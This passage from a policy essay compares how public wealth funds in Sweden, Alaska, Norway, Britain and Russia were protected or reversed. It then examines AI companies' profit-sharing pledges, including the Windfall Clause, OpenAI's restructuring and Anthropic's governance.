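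Employers fought the weak version as hard as they had fought the strong one. While they campaigned, the share of Swedes who opposed the funds rose from 38% in September 1981 to 57% in August 1982. On October 4, 1983, at least 75,000 people marched against the funds. But the Social Democrats won the elections of 1982 and 1985, and in 1985 voters ranked the funds only sixteenth among the issues that mattered to them. The share of entrepreneurs who called the funds the biggest threat they faced fell from 72% in 1983 to 14% by 1988.

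The campaign therefore explains why the law was weak better than why the funds ended. They ended because the Social Democrats lost the 1991 election and Carl Bildt's new centre-right government made abolishing them its first bill. By then the funds held 20.1 billion kronor in assets. Together they were the eighth-largest owner on the Stockholm exchange, with shares worth 2.6% of its total value.

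Poor returns were not the main reason Sweden abolished its wage-earner funds. Pontusson and Kuruvilla found in *Swedish wage-earner funds* (1992) that the funds had generally met their financial targets. Westerberg reports that they were 2.3 billion kronor short of their target at the end of 1991, but 7.7 billion ahead of it two years earlier, before share prices fell.

Bildt's government rushed to sell the shares before the 1994 election. It put 6.5 billion kronor into two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure, and gave stakes in them to the firms that had paid the most profit tax. About 16,000 smaller firms got shares in regional offshoots. About 10 billion went to research foundations, and 1.7 billion to turning two state universities into private foundations. Share prices rose during the sale, so the government could give research another 8 billion. Westerberg puts the total at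 about 27 billion kronor, roughly a quarter of which went back to companies that had paid the tax. None of it went to workers as such. Bure later became a major investor in private hospitals and schools.

The state auditors estimated that the haste had cost 3 billion kronor, but Bildt's government wanted to make the funds impossible to restore. Once independent foundations and thousands of firms owned the money, a later government would have had to confiscate it to get it back. The Social Democrats did not try when they returned to power in 1994. They turned what was left, about 370 million kronor, into a small pension fund.

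Swedish workers had no individual accounts in the funds, so the government did not have to confiscate anything from them. Split among about 4.5 million workers, the 20.1 billion kronor would have come to some 4,500 each. Pensioners did not see a loss either, because the funds were legally part of the pension system and the state owed the same pensions whatever the funds earned. New Politics argues that Meidner's original plan failed mainly because the unions behind it were so centralised, and that employers' opposition mattered less. That centralisation could also explain why so few people defended the funds in 1991. Pontusson and Kuruvilla found that the funds had given workers little influence over companies.

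### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaskans get a cheque every year from their state's fund, though they do not own it individually either. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's oil and mineral royalties, and similar income, into a Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. To spend it on anything else, politicians would need the approval of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

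The constitution is much looser about the fund's income, which goes to the state budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Since 1982 the income has gone into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary law. Another law set the dividend formula. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents, after some small adjustments. For 2016, Keithley calculates in *What would the amount of the PFD have been* that $2.758 billion was available for distribution. Half of that, divided among the 638,000 people who received a dividend, would have been about $2,100 each.

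Newsday reports that supporters of the dividend wanted residents to have a stake in the fund so they would protect it. This worked for a long time. In an advisory vote in 1999, 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

### The veto of 2016 and the court's ruling

Alaska has no personal income tax, and when oil prices collapsed in 2014 its budget fell deep into deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the dividend transfer from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but did not hold one. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022.

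One sitting and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, which would leave the governor nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017 (Winfree 2017, *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*). It reasoned that the state's constitution forbids setting aside revenue for a special purpose, because its drafters wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The 1976 amendment exempted only money going into the fund, so the dividend needs an appropriation every year, which the governor can veto.

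The dividend had been vulnerable from the start. The legislature had appropriated money for it every year since 1982, apparently in case the constitution required an appropriation. The amount followed the formula for 34 years, so the dividend looked automatic.

Since the veto, the legislature has picked its own figure. The table compares several years of payments with what the formula would have given.

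| Year | Paid per person | Under the formula | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | 100% |
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,100 | 49% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | about $2,350 | 47% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | well over $3,000 | under 44% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | about $3,640 | 47% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,900 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,800 | 32% |

The payments up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the 2025 payment from Fortune (2025), and the 2026 payment from White's *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (2026). The 2024 payment includes $298 of "energy relief" and the 2026 payment includes $200. No official body regularly publishes the formula amounts, so their sources vary by year. The 2017 amount comes from Alaska Dispatch News (2017), the 2023 amount from Juneau Empire, the 2024 amount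 from Keithley's *The Legislature to Alaska families*, and the 2026 amount from Alaska Public Media's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026). The 2025 amount is from the governor's proposed budget, as reported in Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*.

High oil prices helped to raise the 2022 payment to $3,284, the largest in recent years. Keithley calculates that, even with that year included, Alaskans received only 48% of the formula amount from 2016 to 2024, an average shortfall of $1,659 a year. He campaigns for larger dividends, but anyone can check his calculations against the fund's accounts. Adding 2025 and 2026 brings the total shortfall to about $20,400 a person.

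The Alaska Permanent Fund grew from $61 billion in 2017 to $86.3 billion in February 2026. Since 2018 the state has drawn on it every year, now at 5% of its average value, to pay for both public services and dividends. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025) shows the draw rising from $2.7 billion to $3.7 billion in six years, while the share that went to the dividend fell from 38% to 25%, or to about 30% if the energy relief paid with the dividend is included.

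### Why 600,000 recipients could not stop the cuts

Almost every voter in Alaska receives the dividend, so it should have a stronger constituency than Union veterans' pensions ever had, but the same voters use the schools and roads that compete with it for money. According to Chilkat Valley News, the fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year. Alaska Public Media reports that the full $3,800 dividend would have cost $2.4 billion in 2026, when the state usually has $6 billion or $7 billion of unrestricted money in its budget. The Miami Herald reported that the House settled on $1,000 plus $200 by 21 votes to 19.

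The state could have raised taxes instead of cutting the dividend. A smaller dividend costs a fisherman and a surgeon the same amount, while an income tax would cost the surgeon far more. Matthew Berman, a University of Alaska economist quoted by Keithley, called a cut in the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Neal Foster, a state representative from western Alaska, asked why the state was taking money from low- and middle-income people and nothing from high earners or oil companies. Fewer people would pay those taxes than receive the dividend, but they each have more at stake and are easier to organise.

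Voters have kept the dividend from disappearing. Walker ran for governor again in 2026, and in June he proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That is ten years' worth at the 2025 rate but less than three at the formula rate. By August he wanted to pay a dividend (Stone, 2026, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*), and he lost the election.

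Chilkat Valley News also notes that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The payment rose in 2022, 2024 and 2026. But oil prices also jumped in 2022 and 2026, because of wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the $1,200 paid in 2026 was less than the $1,312 paid in 2023, when there was no state election. Three elections are too few to separate the effect of elections from that of oil prices.

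### What the constitution does not cover

Alaska's constitution protects the dollar amount of the principal but not its purchasing power. At 3% inflation, the principal loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years if nothing is added. To prevent this, the legislature has to vote to move money from the earnings reserve into the principal. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2023) lists no transfer for inflation in five of the seven budget years from 2016 to 2022, though the legislature also added $4 billion in 2020 and again in 2022. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports no inflation transfer in either of the last two years.

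The corporation's trustees want to merge the two accounts so that the yearly draw could continue even if the earnings reserve ran out. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, objects that the state would then draw on what is now protected principal in bad years. He would accept a merger only with a cap on spending and a constitutional right for residents to half of each draw. He estimates that residents' half would pay about 71% of the old formula amount between 2028 and 2036, more than twice the share that Alaskans received in 2025 and 2026. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans to seek an amendment on the fund and has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a broader compromise.

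### Norway's spending guideline

Norway's oil fund pays no dividend to citizens. Parliament created it in 1990, and the state's net income from oil and gas goes into it. Money can leave the fund only by a vote of parliament and only for the state budget, where it helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. The Hoover Institution puts the fund at roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian.

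In 2001 Norway's Labour government proposed a guideline that the state should, over time, spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, then estimated at 4% a year. If the fund earns that return, it keeps its purchasing power. The government can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. In 2017 the government lowered the rate to 3% because it expected weaker returns. On a $2 trillion fund, 3% is $60 billion a year.

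Any majority in parliament could pass a budget that ignores the guideline, because it is in neither the constitution nor the law that governs the fund. It has lasted because most parties accepted it in 2001 and none of the likely governing parties has since thought it worthwhile to leave the agreement. The right-wing Progress Party rejected the guideline and campaigned to spend more of the money at home. In 2013 it entered government with the Conservatives, who supported the guideline. The Progress Party's leader, Siv Jensen, became finance minister, accepted the guideline and lowered the rate.

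This is weaker evidence for informal agreements than it seems, because Norway's politicians have had to give up very little to keep this one. The fund was worth about 600 billion kroner at the end of 2001, and 4% of that was 24 billion. It is now worth about 20 trillion, and 3% of that is 600 billion. Every government since 2001 has therefore been able to spend far more oil money than its predecessors while staying roughly within the guideline. Alaska's politicians broke with their formula when following it would have meant raising taxes or cutting services. Norway's have not yet faced a choice like that, and nobody knows what they would do if the fund lost half its value and did not recover.

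### Britain's Child Trust Funds

Norway's citizens have no individual shares in the country's oil fund that they could sell or defend in court. Britain tried individual ownership on a small scale. From 2005, every child born since September 2002 whose family received child benefit got an account containing £250 of public money, or £500 if the family was poor. The government promised another payment when the child turned seven. Families could add their own savings, and nobody could withdraw money until the child turned 18.

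A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010, facing a large budget deficit. It reduced the first payment, cancelled the payments at age seven from that August, and ended the scheme for children born after January 2, 2011. This saved about £500 million a year. The money already in some 6 million accounts stayed there, and the oldest account holders could begin withdrawing theirs in September 2020.

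British courts could not have stopped Parliament from taking the money back, because they cannot strike down its acts. But ministers would have had to empty accounts in the names of millions of children, and some of those accounts also held grandparents' savings. Ending new payments was much easier politically, since most of the people who lost out had not yet been born.

The scheme was therefore partially reversed, even by the narrowest definition of reversal. A child born in 2005 kept the first payment but lost the second, which the government had also promised. A child born in 2012 got nothing, though the government had presented the accounts as something every future child would have. Individual title protected only the money the state had already paid.

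By 2024 about 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, often because they did not know the accounts existed. The tax authority had opened many of these accounts when parents did not.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia gave people individual ownership on a far larger scale and left them free to sell it. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. About 144 million people collected one. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would eventually be worth as much as two Volga cars.

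Owners could use the voucher to bid for shares, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it immediately. Prices in Russia had risen about 26-fold during 1992, wiping out most people's savings, and few people could judge what a steelworks was worth. Many sold their vouchers, which fetched between about $5 and $20 during the programme. Others gave theirs to investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money. Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own company's shares on favourable terms, and managers then bought out many of the workers. At voucher auction prices, Russian industry as a whole was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen.

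By the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994, much of the ownership had already moved to people with cash, information and connections, so no later government had to take the vouchers back. In 1995 and 1996, a separate programme concentrated wealth further by selling shares in the largest oil and metal companies to a few bankers.

Some people were right to sell, since many of the companies turned out to be worthless. A pensioner who took $10 in 1993 did better than one whose investment fund vanished. Still, people who could not pay for food could not wait for a better price, so their sales were hardly free choices. An 18-year lock like the one on Britain's accounts would have prevented these sales, but it would also have kept the money from Russian families during the worst years of the crisis.

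### What each design protected

| Scheme | Protected | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Existing shareholders, through purchases at market prices and the 8% limit | The whole principal |
| Alaska | The principal, in dollars | The dividend, and the principal's purchasing power |
| Norway | The principal, while the parties agree | Everything, if a majority changes its mind |
| Britain | Money already in accounts | Payments still to come |
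| Russia | The right to own a voucher | The value, if the owner had to sell early |

None of these schemes gave people both a principal they could not sell and a payout they could claim in court. Keithley's proposal for Alaska would do both, by keeping the fund in collective ownership and fixing each resident's share of the draw in the constitution. But a state that owes half of every draw to its residents has less money to use in a recession, which is why Alaska's constitution limited such commitments to begin with.

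### Whether owning the oil made the difference

A sceptic could reply that Alaska and Norway are poor guides to a fund built on private companies' profits, because the state already owned the oil and there was no former owner to resist. An oilfield also can't move abroad when taxes rise. The Hoover Institution similarly argues that AI is not a natural resource and that its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate, which they may do less if they expect to hand over the results.

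Governments can collect money from oil more easily than from most other industries. Sweden built its funds by taxing firms, which organised against the scheme for over a decade and got some of the money back. Alaska's oil companies had no comparable claim to the royalties, since they had agreed to pay them as a condition of drilling on state land. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, a rate that would drive most other industries out of the country.

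Ownership of the resource explains much less about whether a state later keeps its promise. Britain owned its North Sea oil, but its governments in the 1980s spent the revenue as it arrived and built no fund. Alaska owned its oil, but Walker still halved the dividend. The British children's accounts were funded from ordinary taxes, yet the deposits in them survived a change of government.

Oil money also makes up less of these funds than their reputation suggests. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund has earned $114.5 billion from its investments since 1977 and still holds $63.1 billion of that. Deposits account for the remaining $23 billion or so, just over a quarter of the fund's value. The investment earnings came from shares, bonds and property that the fund mostly bought from private owners at market prices,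 so the sellers had no reason to want the assets back. Sweden's funds had bought their shares the same way, and the complaints came from the firms that had paid the tax, not from the people who had sold the shares.

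## What AI companies have pledged, and who could undo it

Swedish firms spent a decade fighting the wage-earner funds because the government was taking their money. A company that volunteers part of its future profits avoids that fight, at least at first. But the company also writes the terms, so its promise is worth little if it can change them later or if nobody could sue it for not paying.

### The Windfall Clause

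The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors designed at Oxford, is the most detailed plan for such a promise. AI firms would sign it while a windfall was still a remote possibility. Each would agree to give away a share of its yearly pre-tax profit that rises as the profit grows relative to world output. *The Windfall Clause* applies illustrative rates to a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

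| Part of the firm's profit | Rate | Profit in this part | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and his co-authors found no firm in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output. Apple's were about 0.06% in 2018. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the 20% rate would start at a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that pace, its adjusted operating profit is a little over $7 billion a year, which would have to grow about 160-fold before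 the 20% rate applied.

A test based on profit also misses much of what people would call a windfall. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its owners can become very rich from a rising share price while the company spends its revenue on computing and reports little profit. O'Keefe and his co-authors think a clause based on market value is promising, because a firm can't easily push down its share price without angering shareholders. But such a clause could require payments in years when the firm made no profit.

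The clause would be a contract between the firm and a "distributor", a body that receives the money, spends it for the public good, and could sue if the firm did not pay. The 1% rate matters mainly for legal reasons, since a firm that had made small payments for years would find it hard to argue that it had never meant to be bound. The firm could not escape by moving profits to a subsidiary, because the clause would count those too. It also could not gain much by selling its AI business to a firm that hadn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit. But the contract would bind only the company, and its researchers could still leave. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a clause signed by OpenAI would not have bound Anthropic.

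Company directors are also supposed to act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might sue over a gift of $488 billion. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signed. If a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, they put that cost at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to discount at 10%, gives about $1.1 billion.)

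No leading AI company has announced that it has signed a Windfall Clause.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI had already made a similar promise. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control because it needed billions of dollars for computing. Investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. OpenAI (2019) said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. On that forecast, nearly all the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

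The cap was a term in private agreements that OpenAI negotiated separately with each investor. In the announcement, OpenAI also said, "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The Economist and The Information reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this, according to a post called *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At that pace, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years, so the promise would have weakened even if nobody had abolished it.

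In 2024 OpenAI proposed to go much further and end the nonprofit's control of the company. People who might have benefited from the nonprofit's money could not simply sue, because the law generally leaves the supervision of charities to state officials. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a review in October 2024. Critics petitioned Bonta to intervene, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was meeting its legal obligations. That spring, after pressure from both attorneys general, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

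OpenAI still removed the cap. Since October 28, 2025, everyone with a stake in the company has held ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year.

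### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

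These terms are much firmer than a blog post, but they leave gaps. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no veto. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its own board could give up. The terms end only if both sides consent, but the attorney general is elected, and a successor might be more willing to agree. The rule that puts the mission above the shareholders covers safety and security, but not the directors' decisions about how much money to share.

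Most of the people who would have to enforce the Foundation's rights against the company are the company's own directors. When the deal closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, and one of them was to leave the company's board within a year. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered a request for details of how it would keep the Foundation independent. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

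The nonprofit tried to use its power once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the legal power to choose who ran the company, but in practice the staff and investors decided. The attorneys general have since strengthened the board's legal power but done little about the power of staff and investors.

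### A broken pledge or a better-funded one

Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI broke its pledge. The nonprofit, he says, had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and ended up with 26% of it. He accepts that the original restructuring plan would have been worse, but compares the result to talking a mugger down to half your money. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), presents the change as an improvement because the nonprofit now has a way to get major resources "before AGI arrives", meaning before AI can match people at most work. Under the earlier cap on investors' returns, it might have waited decades for its first dollar.

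Both can be right, depending on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The caps were private, so suppose they would have allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

| Total that OpenAI's owners eventually receive | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
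| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

In this example the nonprofit does better with shares unless OpenAI's owners receive more than about $1.35 trillion. The warrant would narrow the gap in the bottom rows, but OpenAI says only that it could bring "significant additional equity". Selling new shares to investors would have the opposite effect, because it would shrink the Foundation's percentage.

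The new arrangement is probably better for the public if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and far worse if AI produces the enormous gains that the cap was meant to share. OpenAI did reverse its 2019 pledge, because the pledge was about those gains. But unlike most of Sherman's settlers, the nonprofit got something valuable in return.

The nonprofit's board approved the deal unanimously after consulting independent financial advisers, and Delaware hired its own. The board was legally free to refuse, unlike the freed people who signed labour contracts in 1866. But its members were also responsible for a company that wanted to raise far more money, and investors prefer shares with uncapped returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* concluded that questions remained about the deal's fairness.

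### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation said in October 2025 that it would initially commit $25 billion to medical research and protection against AI risks. It also had a $50 million People-First AI Fund. In May 2026 it committed another $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption from AI and to test new ways of sharing the gains, as Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reported.

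That $250 million comes closest to what most people would understand by sharing the windfall, and it is about a fifth of 1% of the Foundation's original $130 billion. If the Foundation paid out 4% of its assets a year, it would spend $5.2 billion. Even the whole $130 billion would come to only about $16 for each person on earth, which suggests why the Foundation funds research instead of sending cheques. (At the company's June 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion, or $27 each.)

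The Foundation may well be right that a cure for a disease would do more good than $16, but no patient or displaced worker has a claim to any of the money. The published conditions do not require the Foundation to spend a particular sum in any year, and its $25 billion commitment came without a deadline. As with Alaska's fund, the law protects the principal better than the payout. The Foundation could keep all its shares and give away very little for twenty years, and justify this as saving for the future.

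### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main commitment concerns who runs the company, not who gets the money. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company now is. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

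Before the filing, according to the pseudonymous author loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, so it lacked the majority it was entitled to. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and an investors' representative. If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

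The trust's powers also have limits, which outsiders can't fully see because its founding agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, whom the trust is meant to check, can overrule it if they act together. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, so its power may grow over time, unlike that of most bodies that have guarded pledges.

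Anthropic has no charity among its controlling owners whose interests an attorney general could defend. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation like Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A large investor might sue, but investors rarely have reason to complain that a company gives the public too little.

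### Selling shares to the public

Both companies have taken steps towards a stock-market listing. OpenAI filed confidential papers in June 2026, but said it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Anthropic published its filing on October 26 and has applied to trade on the Nasdaq.

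A stock market listing would make existing pledges easier to pay. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which are hard to sell in large amounts while the company is private. Once the shares trade freely, the Foundation could sell some each year and spend the proceeds. It would keep its power to appoint directors, which comes from its special shares.

New pledges would become harder to make once a company lists its shares, however. People who buy the shares will have paid a price that assumes they get their full portion of future profits, and they would lose money if the company later adopted a cap they never agreed to. Existing shareholders resisted Meidner's plan in Sweden for the same reason. A pledge already in the company's charter when it lists would be safer, because buyers would know about it and pay less for the shares.

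Anthropic has limited the influence of its new shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*) that it was meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. Because those shareholders could not outvote them, the founders could be more generous than the market would like or less generous than they have promised.

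### What billionaires do with their promises

Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that billionaires should support well-designed taxes on AI wealth, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", as Axios quotes him. He also wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Unless the founders have signed contracts or already moved their shares to a charity, nobody could sue them for breaking this pledge.

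The Giving Pledge shows how such promises tend to turn out. Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010, and the billionaires who sign promise to give away more than half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is not legally binding. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank, found that 32 of the 57 original American signers were still billionaires and that their combined wealth had almost quadrupled. It judged that only one living couple among the 57, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half their wealth. Of the American signers who had died, fewer than half had done so. Most of the money that signers had given went to private foundations, which can hold it for decades.

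Most signers have not broken the pledge, because they have until they die to fulfill it. But a promise without an earlier deadline becomes harder to keep as a fortune grows. Someone who starts with $10 billion, earns 10% a year and gives away 4% a year will have given away nearly $6 billion after ten years and be about $7 billion richer. We also can't tell what the signers would have given without the pledge, but O'Keefe and his co-authors cite psychological studies suggesting that people give more when they commit in advance.

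Promises tied to an event may work better. Members of the Founders Pledge commit to giving a percentage of what they receive when they sell their companies. When Google filed to list its shares in 2004, it promised about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year. A listing gives founders a price and a chance to sell, so it would be a natural time for Anthropic's founders to start giving. They would not lose control by giving, because the share that carries their votes has no claim on profits.

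### Whether a rich enough firm could ignore its pledge

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning doubt that a pledge could bind a firm as large as the Windfall Clause imagines. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, which they wrote, argues that a company whose profits exceeded 1% of world output would have so much influence that it could overturn the commitment, find a way round it or ignore it. In Noema they add the Medici and the American robber barons as examples of rich people who rewrote the rules. (Their first article also says that a firm earning 10% of world output would give away only about 1.81% of its profits. This is a slip, because 1.81% is the share of world output. The firm would give away about 18% of its profits.)

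They also make an argument that points the other way. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of only about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, yet the US government broke it up. Britain took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. Governments might therefore split or nationalise an AI company long before it owed much under the clause. O'Keefe and his co-authors are less sure, because American law does not forbid being a monopoly, only becoming or remaining one by unfair means. Both outcomes are possible, and the clause would do little in either case.

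*The Windfall Clause* concedes that a signatory firm might bribe officials, threaten witnesses or have better lawyers. It suggests making the firm pay the distributors' legal costs, and giving the distributors part ownership of the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures would help the distributors in a lawsuit, but not if the firm could ignore the ruling.

The best reply to the critics is that firms have good reason to sign early. While a windfall looks unlikely, a promise to share it has little expected cost, and it brings immediate benefits such as goodwill from staff and governments. If many firms sign early, sharing becomes normal, and a firm that later refuses will stand out. O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that this opportunity will close, because a firm that already expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

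OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is the closest thing to a test of this reply, and it supports only half of it. The cap did cost OpenAI little in 2019, when the company had about 100 employees and described its return to investors as something to work out later. But it did not become a standard. Anthropic and Musk's xAI became public benefit corporations without a nonprofit to receive profits above a cap, and OpenAI moved to the same legal form in 2025. Investors could put their money into a rival without a cap, a weakness that O'Keefe and his co-authors had recognised in their own plan. They had suggested giving the windfall's distributors shares instead of cash, which is roughly what OpenAI's nonprofit ended up with.

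The critics' prediction was not quite right either. OpenAI negotiated for a year with two state officials who could have sued, gave up 26% of the company and accepted enforceable conditions, rather than ignoring its promise or defeating it in court. It may have done so because it was still far from the size that worries Huang and Manning. It needed both states' approval to raise money, whereas a company with profits of 1% of world output would not need to raise any.

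## Proposals to give the public a stake in AI

A company can outgrow a promise it wrote itself, so some politicians want the public to own part of the company. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all backed some version of this idea. Their plans range from a few lines in a discussion paper to a finished bill, and none had become law by early December. A later government could stop them by withholding money, selling the shares, replacing the managers or repealing the law.

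### What OpenAI and Trump have offered

OpenAI's April paper on industrial policy includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". As Futurism quotes the plan, officials and AI companies would decide together where the initial money came from, and the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the paper but had not proposed a size for the fund, a payment formula or a way to choose the managers, so there was no specific commitment for a later government to reverse.

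In July the Financial Times reported a more definite offer, under which OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares, a stake The Decoder values at more than $40 billion. The proposal also called for every leading American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into a shared fund modelled on Alaska's. The talks had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual", and Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

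The shares might instead go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A later government could sell shares held by the Treasury and spend the money in a single budget, but if the shares were in millions of children's accounts, it would have to take them from each child.

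Trump has talked about public stakes in AI companies without setting terms. He said the public could "essentially become a partner", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Vice President Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, as Morales reported in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (2026). The companies would give the shares voluntarily. By July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

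A public stake in AI companies could leave households with no claim to the gains, as the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel does. Intel's shares rose nearly 400% between August 2025 and July 2026, but the gain belongs to the Treasury. The president was able to buy into Intel under a law that subsidises chip factories, but a stake in the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress. That act could also settle who gets the money.

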